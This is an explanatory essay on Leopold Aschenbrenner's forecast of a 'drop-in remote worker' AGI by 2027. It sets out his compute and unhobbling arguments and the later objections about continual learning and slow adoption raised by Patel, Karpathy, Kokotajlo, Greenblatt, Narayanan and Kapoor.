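# The "drop-in remote worker": Leopold Aschenbrenner's picture of AGI

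## What Aschenbrenner meant by a "drop-in remote worker"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that works at human level across most cognitive tasks. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) described it more concretely as a "drop-in remote worker", a system that a company could take on like a new employee who works from home, and that could do that employee's whole job through a computer. He thought such a system could exist by the end of 2027.

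Until April 2024, Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He then founded an investment fund with the same name as the essays. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Eva Roytburg, 2026) reported that the fund grew to $45 billion. Losses on borrowed money then cut it to about $10 billion in July 2026.

### An agent instead of a better chatbot

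When the essays came out in June 2024, most people knew AI as a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers a typed message and then waits for the next one. An agent works towards a goal over many steps. It opens files, runs programs, checks the result and decides what to do next without a new prompt each time.

The same underlying model can drive either, so Aschenbrenner distinguishes two kinds of progress. The first is making the model itself more capable. He tracks this in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training computation, adjusted for better algorithms. One OOM is a tenfold increase, and two OOMs are a hundredfold increase. The second, which he calls "unhobbling", is removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His example is a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. With a scratchpad, the same person would do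 much better without being any cleverer. Language models improved similarly once people got them to write out their reasoning step by step.

Aschenbrenner expects unhobbling to end with the drop-in remote worker. He describes an agent that "joins your company, is onboarded like a new human hire", messages its colleagues on Slack (a workplace chat service) and uses the company's software. It makes pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that other programmers review before accepting. Given a big project, it completes on its own what would take a person weeks, and it does so in less time, because he imagines the model producing its reasoning faster than anyone could read it.

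"Drop-in" means that a company could onboard the agent like a new employee, without having to change much. A new hire reads the company's documents and old messages, talks to the team and learns its private code, and Aschenbrenner wants the agent to absorb all of that context too. In a footnote he compares two ways of getting value out of AI. A firm can rebuild a workflow around a chatbot and train its engineers to use it, for a productivity gain of perhaps 25%, or it can onboard a model that takes an engineer's place. He expects the second to be so much easier that economic value could jump when such agents arrive. "Remote" means that the worker can do anything a person could do from home through a screen, but not physical work.

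He contrasts this with a picture he calls completely wrong, "GPT-6 ChatGPT", meaning the familiar chatbot with a much smarter model inside. The chatbots of mid-2024 had no long-term memory and very limited use of a computer. They mostly answered without thinking first, could hold only short exchanges, and knew next to nothing about the user's employer. A smarter model with the same limits would give better answers but change little about the user's workday. If a payroll manager asked how to tax a relocation payment, a GPT-6 chatbot would give her an expert's answer, but she would still have to find the records, enter the correction and chase the employee for a missing form. The drop-in remote worker would do those tasks too. He thinks models need company context, the ability to keep working on a long problem, and full use of a computer before they can do this.

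### Three tests of AGI

The image is vivid enough to hide the fact that Aschenbrenner uses the word AGI for at least three different things:

- An expert coworker: a model as smart as someone with a PhD that can work alongside people. This is the test closest to the drop-in remote worker.
- An automated AI researcher: a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his own job and that of his friends. He offers this as what he really means by AGI, and complains that other people are "downward-defining" the term until it covers any very good chatbot.
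- Automation of remote work in general: systems able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, which he glosses as all the jobs that could be done remotely.

Aschenbrenner writes as if one generation of systems will pass all three tests at about the same time. That may happen, but a system could easily pass one and fail another. AI research can be done entirely on a computer, as he stresses, so a system that can automate every remote job can also automate AI research. But a system that can automate AI research might not be able to automate every other remote job.

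An agent could automate AI research and still be unable to do another office job. A laboratory might train one on the records of many thousands of machine-learning experiments until it designs and runs experiments better than the staff. The conditions for this are about as good as they get, because everything is code, success is easy to measure, and the people building the agent know the job firsthand and badly want it automated. In an insurance company's claims department, the same agent could fail at judging whether a claimant's story is coherent, calming an angry policyholder and learning which exceptions the regional manager will tolerate.

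An agent could also be a drop-in remote worker and still be hopeless at AI research. An agent in a claims department would fit any normal reading of the phrase if it read the manuals and the message history, settled ordinary claims for weeks, and asked for help only when a sensible employee would. And firms could, at least in principle, automate every remote job without a single drop-in worker, by building a separate system for each job and spending a year on each one.

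None of this contradicts Aschenbrenner, who expects abilities to be uneven. He describes a system that codes better than the best engineers but has blind spots elsewhere, and so needs some human supervision for a while. But whether he was right about AGI depends on which test is used. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, took the AGI of the essays to be technology that automates complex knowledge work at or above human level. That definition is close to the test about remote work in general, and it leaves out onboarding.

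Aschenbrenner's 2027 claim is about whether AI will be able to do a job, not whether it will have replaced the people who do it. He says that social choices or regulation could easily slow the rollout in medicine and law, and in a later essay he expects that rules may keep doctors and lawyers human even where AI is much better at the work. The claim could therefore still be true if a country had as many tax lawyers in 2028 as in 2024. Likewise, a firm laying off its support staff after buying a chatbot is very little evidence about AGI. He allows that robotics may take longer because the machines can't yet do the work, but physical jobs fall outside a definition based on remote work.

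### How sure he was

Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is hard to score as a forecast because he gives no probability. The phrase claims more than "possible" and arguably less than "likely". Elsewhere he says more bluntly that the world is on course for AGI by 2027, but he almost immediately warns that the error bars are large.

He names several ways his forecast could be wrong. AI developers could run out of training data and fail to find a way round the shortage, or the trends of the previous decade could break. Unhobbling might also go less far than he hopes, leaving the world "stuck with merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". In that case, the models could be as intelligent as he predicted and the drop-in remote worker would still not exist. This is probably his most useful hedge, because it separates how intelligent the models become from whether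 they can work as employees. He also mentions that a breakthrough could bring AGI earlier.

"AGI by 2027" is the boldest version of Aschenbrenner's forecast, and he is less definite about the date in two other passages. In an addendum on timing, he says only that the single most likely year for AGI should fall later in the decade, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the median. In his discussion of automated research, he describes a slower path in which systems can do more than 90% of an AI researcher's job in 2027 or 2028 and the big acceleration comes a year later.

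### The version on the podcast

Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner to map out the next few years in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an episode of Patel's podcast released with the essays on 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner's answer was slightly more cautious than the essays. He said that by 2027-2028 models would be as smart as the smartest experts and would "almost" be like a drop-in remote worker. People would talk to them on Zoom and Slack and give them a project. The agent would write a first draft, get feedback, run tests on its code and come back for further instructions. This worker checks in more often than the one in the essays, who goes away for weeks. But about two minutes later he told Patel that with the 2027 model "you just don't need the software engineer".

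The dates differ as well. On the podcast, Aschenbrenner's best guess was that "true AGI" would come with a training cluster (the linked chips on which a company trains a model) of around 10 gigawatts, more power than most US states use. That is three orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10 megawatts he estimated for the cluster behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When Patel assumed the 10-gigawatt cluster would arrive in 2027, Aschenbrenner corrected him, saying it was the 2028 cluster but might come early. Together, the two statements put true AGI at around 2028.

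The essays are not quite definite about the year either. A table in them also places the 10-gigawatt cluster at about 2028, at a cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but Aschenbrenner adds that a cluster of about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, so AGI could still arrive in 2027. A year is small compared with the uncertainty he admits to, but it matters for judging his forecast, because a system that arrived in the autumn of 2028 would miss the date in the essays and fit the one on the podcast.

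Late in the conversation, when Patel pressed him on how fast everything could happen, Aschenbrenner replaced the idea of a single moment with "a bit of an AGI smear". Early systems would do much of an engineer's work while some of the unhobbling was still missing, and progress would speed up sharply once a system could do all of a top researcher's job. This gradual arrival fits badly with the term "drop-in", which suggests that the worker is either ready or not, but it is more believable given how uneven he expects the abilities to be.

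### Why one good worker would be enough

Aschenbrenner uses the image partly to explain how AI companies could recover their spending. He expects companies to spend a trillion dollars on a single training cluster by the end of the decade. Employers worldwide pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so an agent that took over even a fraction of those jobs would bring in enough revenue to cover the cluster.

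The drop-in remote worker plays a larger role in Aschenbrenner's argument about what comes after AGI. He describes an AI researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, interpreting the results and starting again. If a drop-in remote worker can do that job, a laboratory can have as many automated researchers as its chips can run.

His estimate of the number of automated researchers is rough. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, at about a dollar per chip per hour. At the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so the chips together would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match nearly 200 million people thinking day and night. If half the chips are kept for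 experiments, the rest could match about 100 million researchers. The weakest step is the conversion of human thought into tokens, which only works if a token from the model is worth as much as one from a good researcher. He presents the calculation as a check on plausibility and says that the exact numbers don't matter much.

People have to be trained one at a time, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that a laboratory that hired 100,000 of them would get no research done. With AI, the laboratory trains one worker and then copies it, along with everything it has learned about the code, past experiments and how the team works. Spread over millions of copies, the training takes almost no effort per worker.

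Aschenbrenner expects these copies to fit a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. He concedes that the supply of chips for experiments would not grow in step with the number of researchers, and he calls this the most important bottleneck. He therefore claims only a tenfold speed-up from roughly a million times more research effort.

Aschenbrenner writes that it is enough for models to automate AI research, because the automated researchers would then remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else, including robotics. This part of his argument therefore doesn't depend on whether AI can settle insurance claims, and the job of AI researcher matters far more in the essays than any other remote job. A drop-in worker who was excellent at everything except AI research would leave his forecast of superintelligence without its first step.

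## His argument that such a worker could exist by 2027

Aschenbrenner extrapolates how capable AI models will be by the end of 2027, then argues that developers can turn a model that capable into a worker by removing a few specific limits. The extrapolation draws on about a decade of data. His argument about removing the limits relies on some striking examples but no trend line, and critics in 2024 mostly doubted that part.

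### Counting the orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essays, Aschenbrenner starts with the four years between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He compares GPT-2, which could string together a few plausible sentences, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which could write code and do well in most school exams, to a smart high-schooler. He then works out what went into that improvement and whether AI companies could put in as much again by the end of 2027.

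Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of what he calls effective compute. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation counts as one OOM, just as a computer ten times larger does. Using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, he calculates that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computation as training GPT-2. He adds another 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms.

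| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs (best guess 2) |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs (best guess about 5) |

He thought two more OOMs of computation were very likely by the end of 2027, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered a third OOM plausible, but it would cost $100 billion or more. Five OOMs is a hundred-thousandfold increase, so if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

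His best guess is slightly above the trend. Computation and algorithmic efficiency had each grown by about half an OOM a year, which adds up to 4 OOMs in four years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 gives nearly five years, which removes most of the difference. The bottom of his range, 3 OOMs, is a bigger problem. It is less than the smallest estimate for the previous jump, so it wouldn't justify expecting another one of the same size.

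The count also depends on the models having enough data to learn from. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion without duplicates. Developers can reuse data, but after about 16 repetitions the benefit falls to almost nothing. Aschenbrenner expects them to overcome this limit, perhaps by having models generate their own practice material. Kannegieter objected that he was trusting researchers to find a solution rather than offering one. Experts have never written down much of what they know, and developers who generate artificial data need some way to check that it resembles the real world.

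Kannegieter also rejected the comparison with a high-schooler. A teenager can learn to drive and usually won't invent court cases for a legal brief, whereas GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter and still fail at both. The extrapolation can survive this objection, since it depends only on models continuing to get much better with each OOM. But the objection matters more for a worker than for a chatbot, because an employer needs every part of a job done, and one serious weakness can make an otherwise capable agent useless.

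### What unhobbling had already done

Aschenbrenner's graph of the trend covers only base models, which are networks trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It leaves out unhobbling, for which he relies on past examples.

One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. However, raters can prefer a model that knows no more than another, simply because its output is an attempt to answer the question. Putting a few examples in GPT-3's prompt also achieved some of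 the gain without any training. Raters preferred the full-size trained model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had these examples.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a test that was closer to real work, in which agents carried out tasks on their own. Aschenbrenner reports that the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI first released on 20%. Later training, better tools and better scaffolding (the software that manages the model's steps) raised this to nearly 40%. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, so a larger or better base model can't explain the rise.

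The pace of unhobbling is much harder to estimate. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such improvements into a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training computation that would have helped as much. Aschenbrenner takes a typical gain of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks, or roughly 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, from this survey. But the gain depends on the task. Writing out the reasoning helps a great deal with mathematics and much less with looking up a fact, so nobody can simply add the gains together.

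Aschenbrenner accepts that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as computation and algorithms. He still judges its gains to be of roughly similar size, which may well be right. But he has no yearly rate for unhobbling, like "half an OOM a year", to extend to 2027. The straight lines on his graph therefore support a forecast of smarter models, but they don't show when a model will be able to do a remote worker's job.

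### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner has a proposal for each of the three things chatbots lacked: company context, persistence on long problems and full use of a computer.

He calls the lack of company knowledge the "onboarding problem". GPT-4 was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and so wasn't much use yet. His solution is a very long context, which is the text a model can take into account at once. Context length grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, enough for many manuals and old messages. With a dictionary and grammar in its context, Gemini could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. A company is harder to learn than a grammar book, though, because colleagues keep much of the relevant knowledge in their heads. Aschenbrenner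 also notes that models couldn't turn what they picked up in context into lasting skill, which is the problem of continual learning.

He thought using a computer was the most straightforward of the three. He compared ChatGPT to a person in a sealed box who could only send texts. Models that understand images as well as text could read a screen, and could then join video calls, send emails and use ordinary software. He added that the full benefit would come only if they could also keep working on long tasks.

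That ability depends on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens. Aschenbrenner guesses that humans think at 100 tokens a minute, which makes this equivalent to a few minutes of thought. At that rate, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens (100 × 60 × 40), and a million tokens is a little over four working weeks.

| Tokens | Human time at 100 tokens a minute | Aschenbrenner's label for the range | Extra test-time compute |
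|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | Hundreds: a few minutes | Starting point |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | Thousands: half an hour | +1 OOM |
| 10,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Tens of thousands: half a workday | +2 OOMs |
| 100,000 | About 2 working days | Hundreds of thousands: a workweek | +3 OOMs |
| 1,000,000 | About 4 weeks | Millions: multiple months | +4 OOMs |

The table converts tokens into hours but doesn't show whether a model can finish the work. The models of 2024 could read very long texts, but when they had to write one, they eventually got stuck or strayed from the task. Small errors build up. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If it never notices a mistake, it will complete the project correctly only about 37% of the time. At 99% per step, it will almost never succeed.

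Aschenbrenner described two possible solutions to this problem to Patel. Larger models make fewer mistakes at each step, so scaling alone might eventually produce a reliable agent. Or a model could learn to notice that something has gone wrong, stop and try another approach, much as someone driving on autopilot starts to concentrate when they reach a construction site. He expected self-correction to be the quicker solution.

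He also thought the drop-in worker would need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4, and "possibly not even that much better". If he is right, an ordinary office worker wouldn't need most of the five OOMs, although an expert or an AI researcher might. The date would then depend almost entirely on unhobbling.

### How far a board game can carry the argument

Aschenbrenner estimates the benefit of one part of unhobbling, extra thinking time, using a result from Hex, a board game in which each of two players tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The program searches through possible moves before it plays, so Jones could vary its thinking time by changing the size of the search. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training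 computation could replace about 15 times more computation during play.

Fifteenfold is about 1.2 OOMs. If the same rate applied to language models, 4 more OOMs of thinking would be worth 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3 OOMs of training. In the essays, Aschenbrenner rounds this to 3, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the podcast, he rounds it to 3.5.

The Hex results don't fully support this. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, which is less than 3 OOMs, so Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs go beyond the range Jones measured. Each program's gains also followed an S-curve and eventually levelled off. And a Hex program can calculate exactly what board each move will produce and whether it has won, whereas an agent negotiating with a supplier can't calculate the supplier's reply in advance.

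Later work on language models suggests that the exchange rate was a good guess. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that saving one OOM of training compute requires about 1.4 OOMs more compute at test time. In its main example, the model with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to match one that used 111,300. This is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 OOMs more, almost exactly the rate in Hex.

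But he also found that the gains level off, and that extra thinking doesn't fully replace a larger model on difficult work. On a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had found a similar limit in competition mathematics. With more time, a small model could beat one 14 times larger on problems it already sometimes solved, but the extra time helped very little on the hardest problems.

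*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds another condition. In its mathematical model, drawing several answers and picking the one with the best score beats further training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough. In an office, extra thinking should therefore help most where the agent can check its own work, for example by running code or reconciling two sets of accounts. It should help less with judging whether a client will like a proposal. If the agent needs a fact about the company that it has never seen, thinking for a month won't supply it.

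### Patel's question about training data

About ten minutes into the podcast, Patel asked where the training data would come from. Models are good at answering questions because they have learned from enormous amounts of text such as Wikipedia. He saw no equivalent data for learning to understand a Zoom call, or to work out from a Slack conversation what a whole project is about.

Aschenbrenner answered that models might need to learn only a few extra skills. They would have to recognise a mistake and go back, make a plan, and write a draft and criticise it. Patel asked why anyone should expect this to be easy, given that few animals can reason deliberately and evolution took a long time to produce the ability in humans.

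Aschenbrenner replied that pretraining (the initial training on text) is a huge advantage because it has already given models a rich picture of the world that developers can build on. He said that young children mostly learn from a teacher, but a good student eventually learns alone, by trying problems, failing and working out why. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and developers reward success, could do something similar for AI. He admitted that this wouldn't be trivial and guessed that it would take between six months and three years. Three years from June 2024 is June 2027, which leaves six months of that year for everything else the worker needs.

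This is a reasonable answer about learning to think for longer, but Aschenbrenner doesn't really explain how a model would learn to follow a project meeting. He also introduced the idea by saying that unlocking long reasoning is not that hard "in the short timelines AI world", which assumes part of what Patel wanted him to show. He is more candid in a footnote to the essays, where he writes that the internet contains very little record of anyone's complete reasoning over a month-long project, and so this ability "will require a new kind of training".

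Aschenbrenner was right that a new kind of training can be cheap. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. In one example, it let a model make good use of about 30 times more tokens, which is 1.5 of Aschenbrenner's 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

However, this training used problems with answers that a computer can check. Kannegieter had raised this difficulty in August 2024. Aschenbrenner's model for how AI could learn beyond human examples was AlphaGo, which studied expert games of Go and then played millions against itself. Unlike most office work, every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss. Kannegieter pointed out that a talk Aschenbrenner cites includes the same caveat.

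### Hidden ability or new ability?

Kannegieter's deeper objection was that unhobbling requires the intelligence it is meant to release. Giving a model a web browser doesn't teach it which pages to trust, and breaking a problem into steps only helps if they are the right steps. He supported this by claiming flatly that language models can't reason, citing ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. OpenAI's later reasoning models soon weakened that evidence. Ord describes them improving steadily on ARC as they spent more computation on each puzzle. Kannegieter's point about judgement doesn't depend on the puzzles and is harder to dismiss.

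In *Former OpenAI Superalignment Researcher*, Julian Bradshaw (2024) shared the essays on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. A commenter there called the step from chatbot to agent a crux of the argument. The commenter found that gap "stubbornly large" and thought long contexts had helped less than expected because models couldn't keep track of what they were doing. Aschenbrenner proposed letting models produce far more tokens while keeping them on track, but the commenter thought the second part merely restated the problem. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, the commenter conceded that Aschenbrenner had apparently known more than he could say.

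A reviewer on the same forum was more sympathetic but questioned the word "unhobbling". If a chatbot gives better answers because the user offers it a tip, it must already have had the ability. It is much less clear that models already have the ability to plan a project over several weeks, and here the reviewer thought the comparison with a high-schooler might overstate GPT-4's ability by about five orders of magnitude. Developers can often bring out a hidden ability with a better prompt or a little training, so 2027 is fairly easy to believe if models already have most of the abilities the worker needs. An ability they don't yet have could take much longer, because developers first have to find out how to teach it.

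## Objections to the milestone and the replies to them

Since 2024, critics have stressed continual learning, or lasting improvement on the job, more than any other missing ability. Others accept that a capable agent may arrive soon but doubt that firms could simply drop it in, or that an employee is the right comparison.

### Learning on the job

A year after he interviewed Aschenbrenner, Patel made continual learning his main objection in a June 2025 essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools to help produce the show, asking models to tidy up automatic transcripts, find clips worth posting and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results 5 out of 10.

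It bothered him more that the models didn't improve with practice and started every session with the same abilities. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

Patel thinks that users teach language models by rewriting the prompt, which he compares to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. In Patel's comparison, the teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone from these notes, however good they became.

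Aschenbrenner proposed solving the onboarding problem with a long context, and Patel found that this partly worked. Once he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs, a model began to suggest good ones, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't preserve enough of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into notes, and it would then undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the notes left out the reason for it. He therefore guessed that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years.

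Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- 2028 for an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites and email people for missing invoices.
- 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

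He bases the tax date on an analogy. He thought AI in 2025 was as good at using a computer as GPT-2 had been at language, and it took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Taken literally, the analogy points to 2029. He has even less evidence for the 2032 date. He argues mainly that seven years is a long time in AI, and admits that he sees no obvious way to add continual learning to current models.

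Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic when he talked to Patel in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him as saying that an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern". He said the agents of 2025 didn't work by that standard because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade. Willison agreed about agents that replace humans but pointed out that good coding agents already existed. Karpathy's estimate is an experienced researcher's judgement, and the quoted passage gives no calculation behind it.

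Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Patel's essay. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. He largely agreed with Patel about the taxes, which he expected AI to manage at about the time it became a superhuman programmer, in early 2028. But he saw a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that once AI can automate programming and then the rest of AI research, an advance that would otherwise have come in 2032 could come within months.

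In *AI 2027*, the "cheap remote worker" appears after AI has automated coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) write in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year. If coding automation does come first, AI's poor learning on the job could delay its use for ordinary office work without delaying the intelligence explosion.

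Kokotajlo also expected a crude form of continual learning to come first, with developers retraining a model every week, and later every day, on fresh data from its work. One known difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which hundreds of small updates cause a model to start losing general abilities it learned earlier. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described this problem on Patel's podcast in September 2026, according to 张's Chinese report on the episode, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Reinforcement learning changes the model less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

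Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change but thought Patel had drawn too sharp a line between human and machine learning. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he suggested that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can use the same signals. Models were worse at this because they learned less from each example and judged their own work less reliably, but both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought most agents failed for simpler reasons, such as getting confused partway through a task.

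Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as much as a top human from the same data and computation, a training run of that size should make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning on the job. He may well be right that the gap in learning efficiency is a matter of degree, but an employer will still prefer a person if an agent needs a thousand corrections to learn what an employee learns from one.

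Patel (2025) initially rejected the idea that automated researchers would solve the problem. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. He also argued that AI companies wouldn't be paying for training environments to teach models Excel and web browsing if they expected the models to learn such skills on the job soon.

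Patel changed his mind within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. Models had solved famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, with little sign that they could generate deep questions of their own. He thinks this style of work is even more valuable in AI research, where a laboratory cares much more about whether a new method works than about why.

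Patel still argues that AI falls short as a remote worker. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He now accepts Kokotajlo's order of events, in which AI can automate AI research while it is still a poor employee.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that the second step follows. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". Patel answered a similar objection by saying that researchers can measure general progress, for example by how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a sensible test of learning speed, but it is much less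 clear that a model that passes it will also learn what a particular podcast host likes.

In an advertisement on the page for the September episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says his podcast team uses an agent called Grok Bot as a producer. It matches his notes to the transcript, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him the best clips. This is close to one of the jobs he had rated 5 out of 10, and the agent does it with the sort of written notes he mocked in the saxophone example. However, a sponsor's advertisement is weak evidence, and he still reviews the clips and employs editors.

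The three researchers on that episode also predicted when the white-collar remote worker itself would arrive. They took it to be an AI that can carry out complex projects within a month and work with other people. 张 reports that O'Neill expected it in about one year if its software had good programming interfaces, or two if it had to use a browser. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, expected a usable but uneven version in about a year. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said three years, because real jobs contain so many rare and miscellaneous tasks. These guesses, counted from September 2026, range from just before Aschenbrenner's deadline to almost two years after it.

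### Whether firms would simply drop it in

Aschenbrenner expects firms to adopt the worker fast enough to produce what he calls a "sonic boom". He explained the idea to Patel in terms of "schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure to make a technology useful. A business could already have done a lot with GPT-4, but only after reorganising itself, which most businesses do slowly. He expects much better agents to arrive before they finish. Because these agents will be easy to integrate, he expects firms to get the benefit of several generations of models at once.

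Suppose an insurer needs three years to rebuild its claims department around a chatbot, and a drop-in worker goes on sale after 18 months. The insurer would abandon the half-finished project and onboard the worker. The insurer's productivity would barely change for 18 months and then jump. Aschenbrenner adds that this may take "a bit of overkill", meaning a model more capable than the task requires, because the extra ability makes it easier to adopt.

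Aschenbrenner was therefore very pessimistic about "wrapper" companies, which build products around another company's model. He told Patel that they were betting on stagnation. Much of what they sell is the schlep, the tedious work of fitting a model into a business, and customers will stop paying for it once agents no longer need it. But some of that work could keep its value, because even a human hire needs accounts, permissions and access to the right records. A company that has already set these up for AI has a head start in bringing in an agent.

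Patel agrees that a true AGI would spread quickly. In his December 2025 essay, he borrows the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants join an economy without anyone having to redesign it first. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to integrate, because it could read a company's files in minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. A firm could also avoid the risk of hiring a person by starting another copy of a model it had already tested. He calls the talk of slow adoption "cope" and concludes that the models weren't capable enough, since the AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what he would expect from AGI.

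This inference works only if firms would adopt a capable agent quickly, because slow adoption would also keep revenue low. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think adoption will be slow. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but are still "normal" technologies.

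*AGI is not a milestone*, published a month later in AI as Normal Technology, applied the idea to AGI. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because people first had to develop useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and change laws. The essay predicts the same for AI and is "extremely skeptical" that firms could drop in an agent without carefully testing it and fitting it into their workflows. People can tolerate a chatbot's errors when they do little harm, but an agent working alone has to be more reliable. The essay's example is booking travel, which is trivial for a person, but nobody had released a useful agent for it by May 2025.

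Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the question in June 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, write it, then check it and take responsibility for it. AI has mostly sped up the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

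This is good evidence that writing code was never the main bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about the drop-in remote worker, who by Aschenbrenner's definition would also make decisions and check the results. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it too, so people will move on to decisions that still give their firm an advantage. They add that someone has to be accountable for the product, and that societies can insist on this through law and shared norms. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

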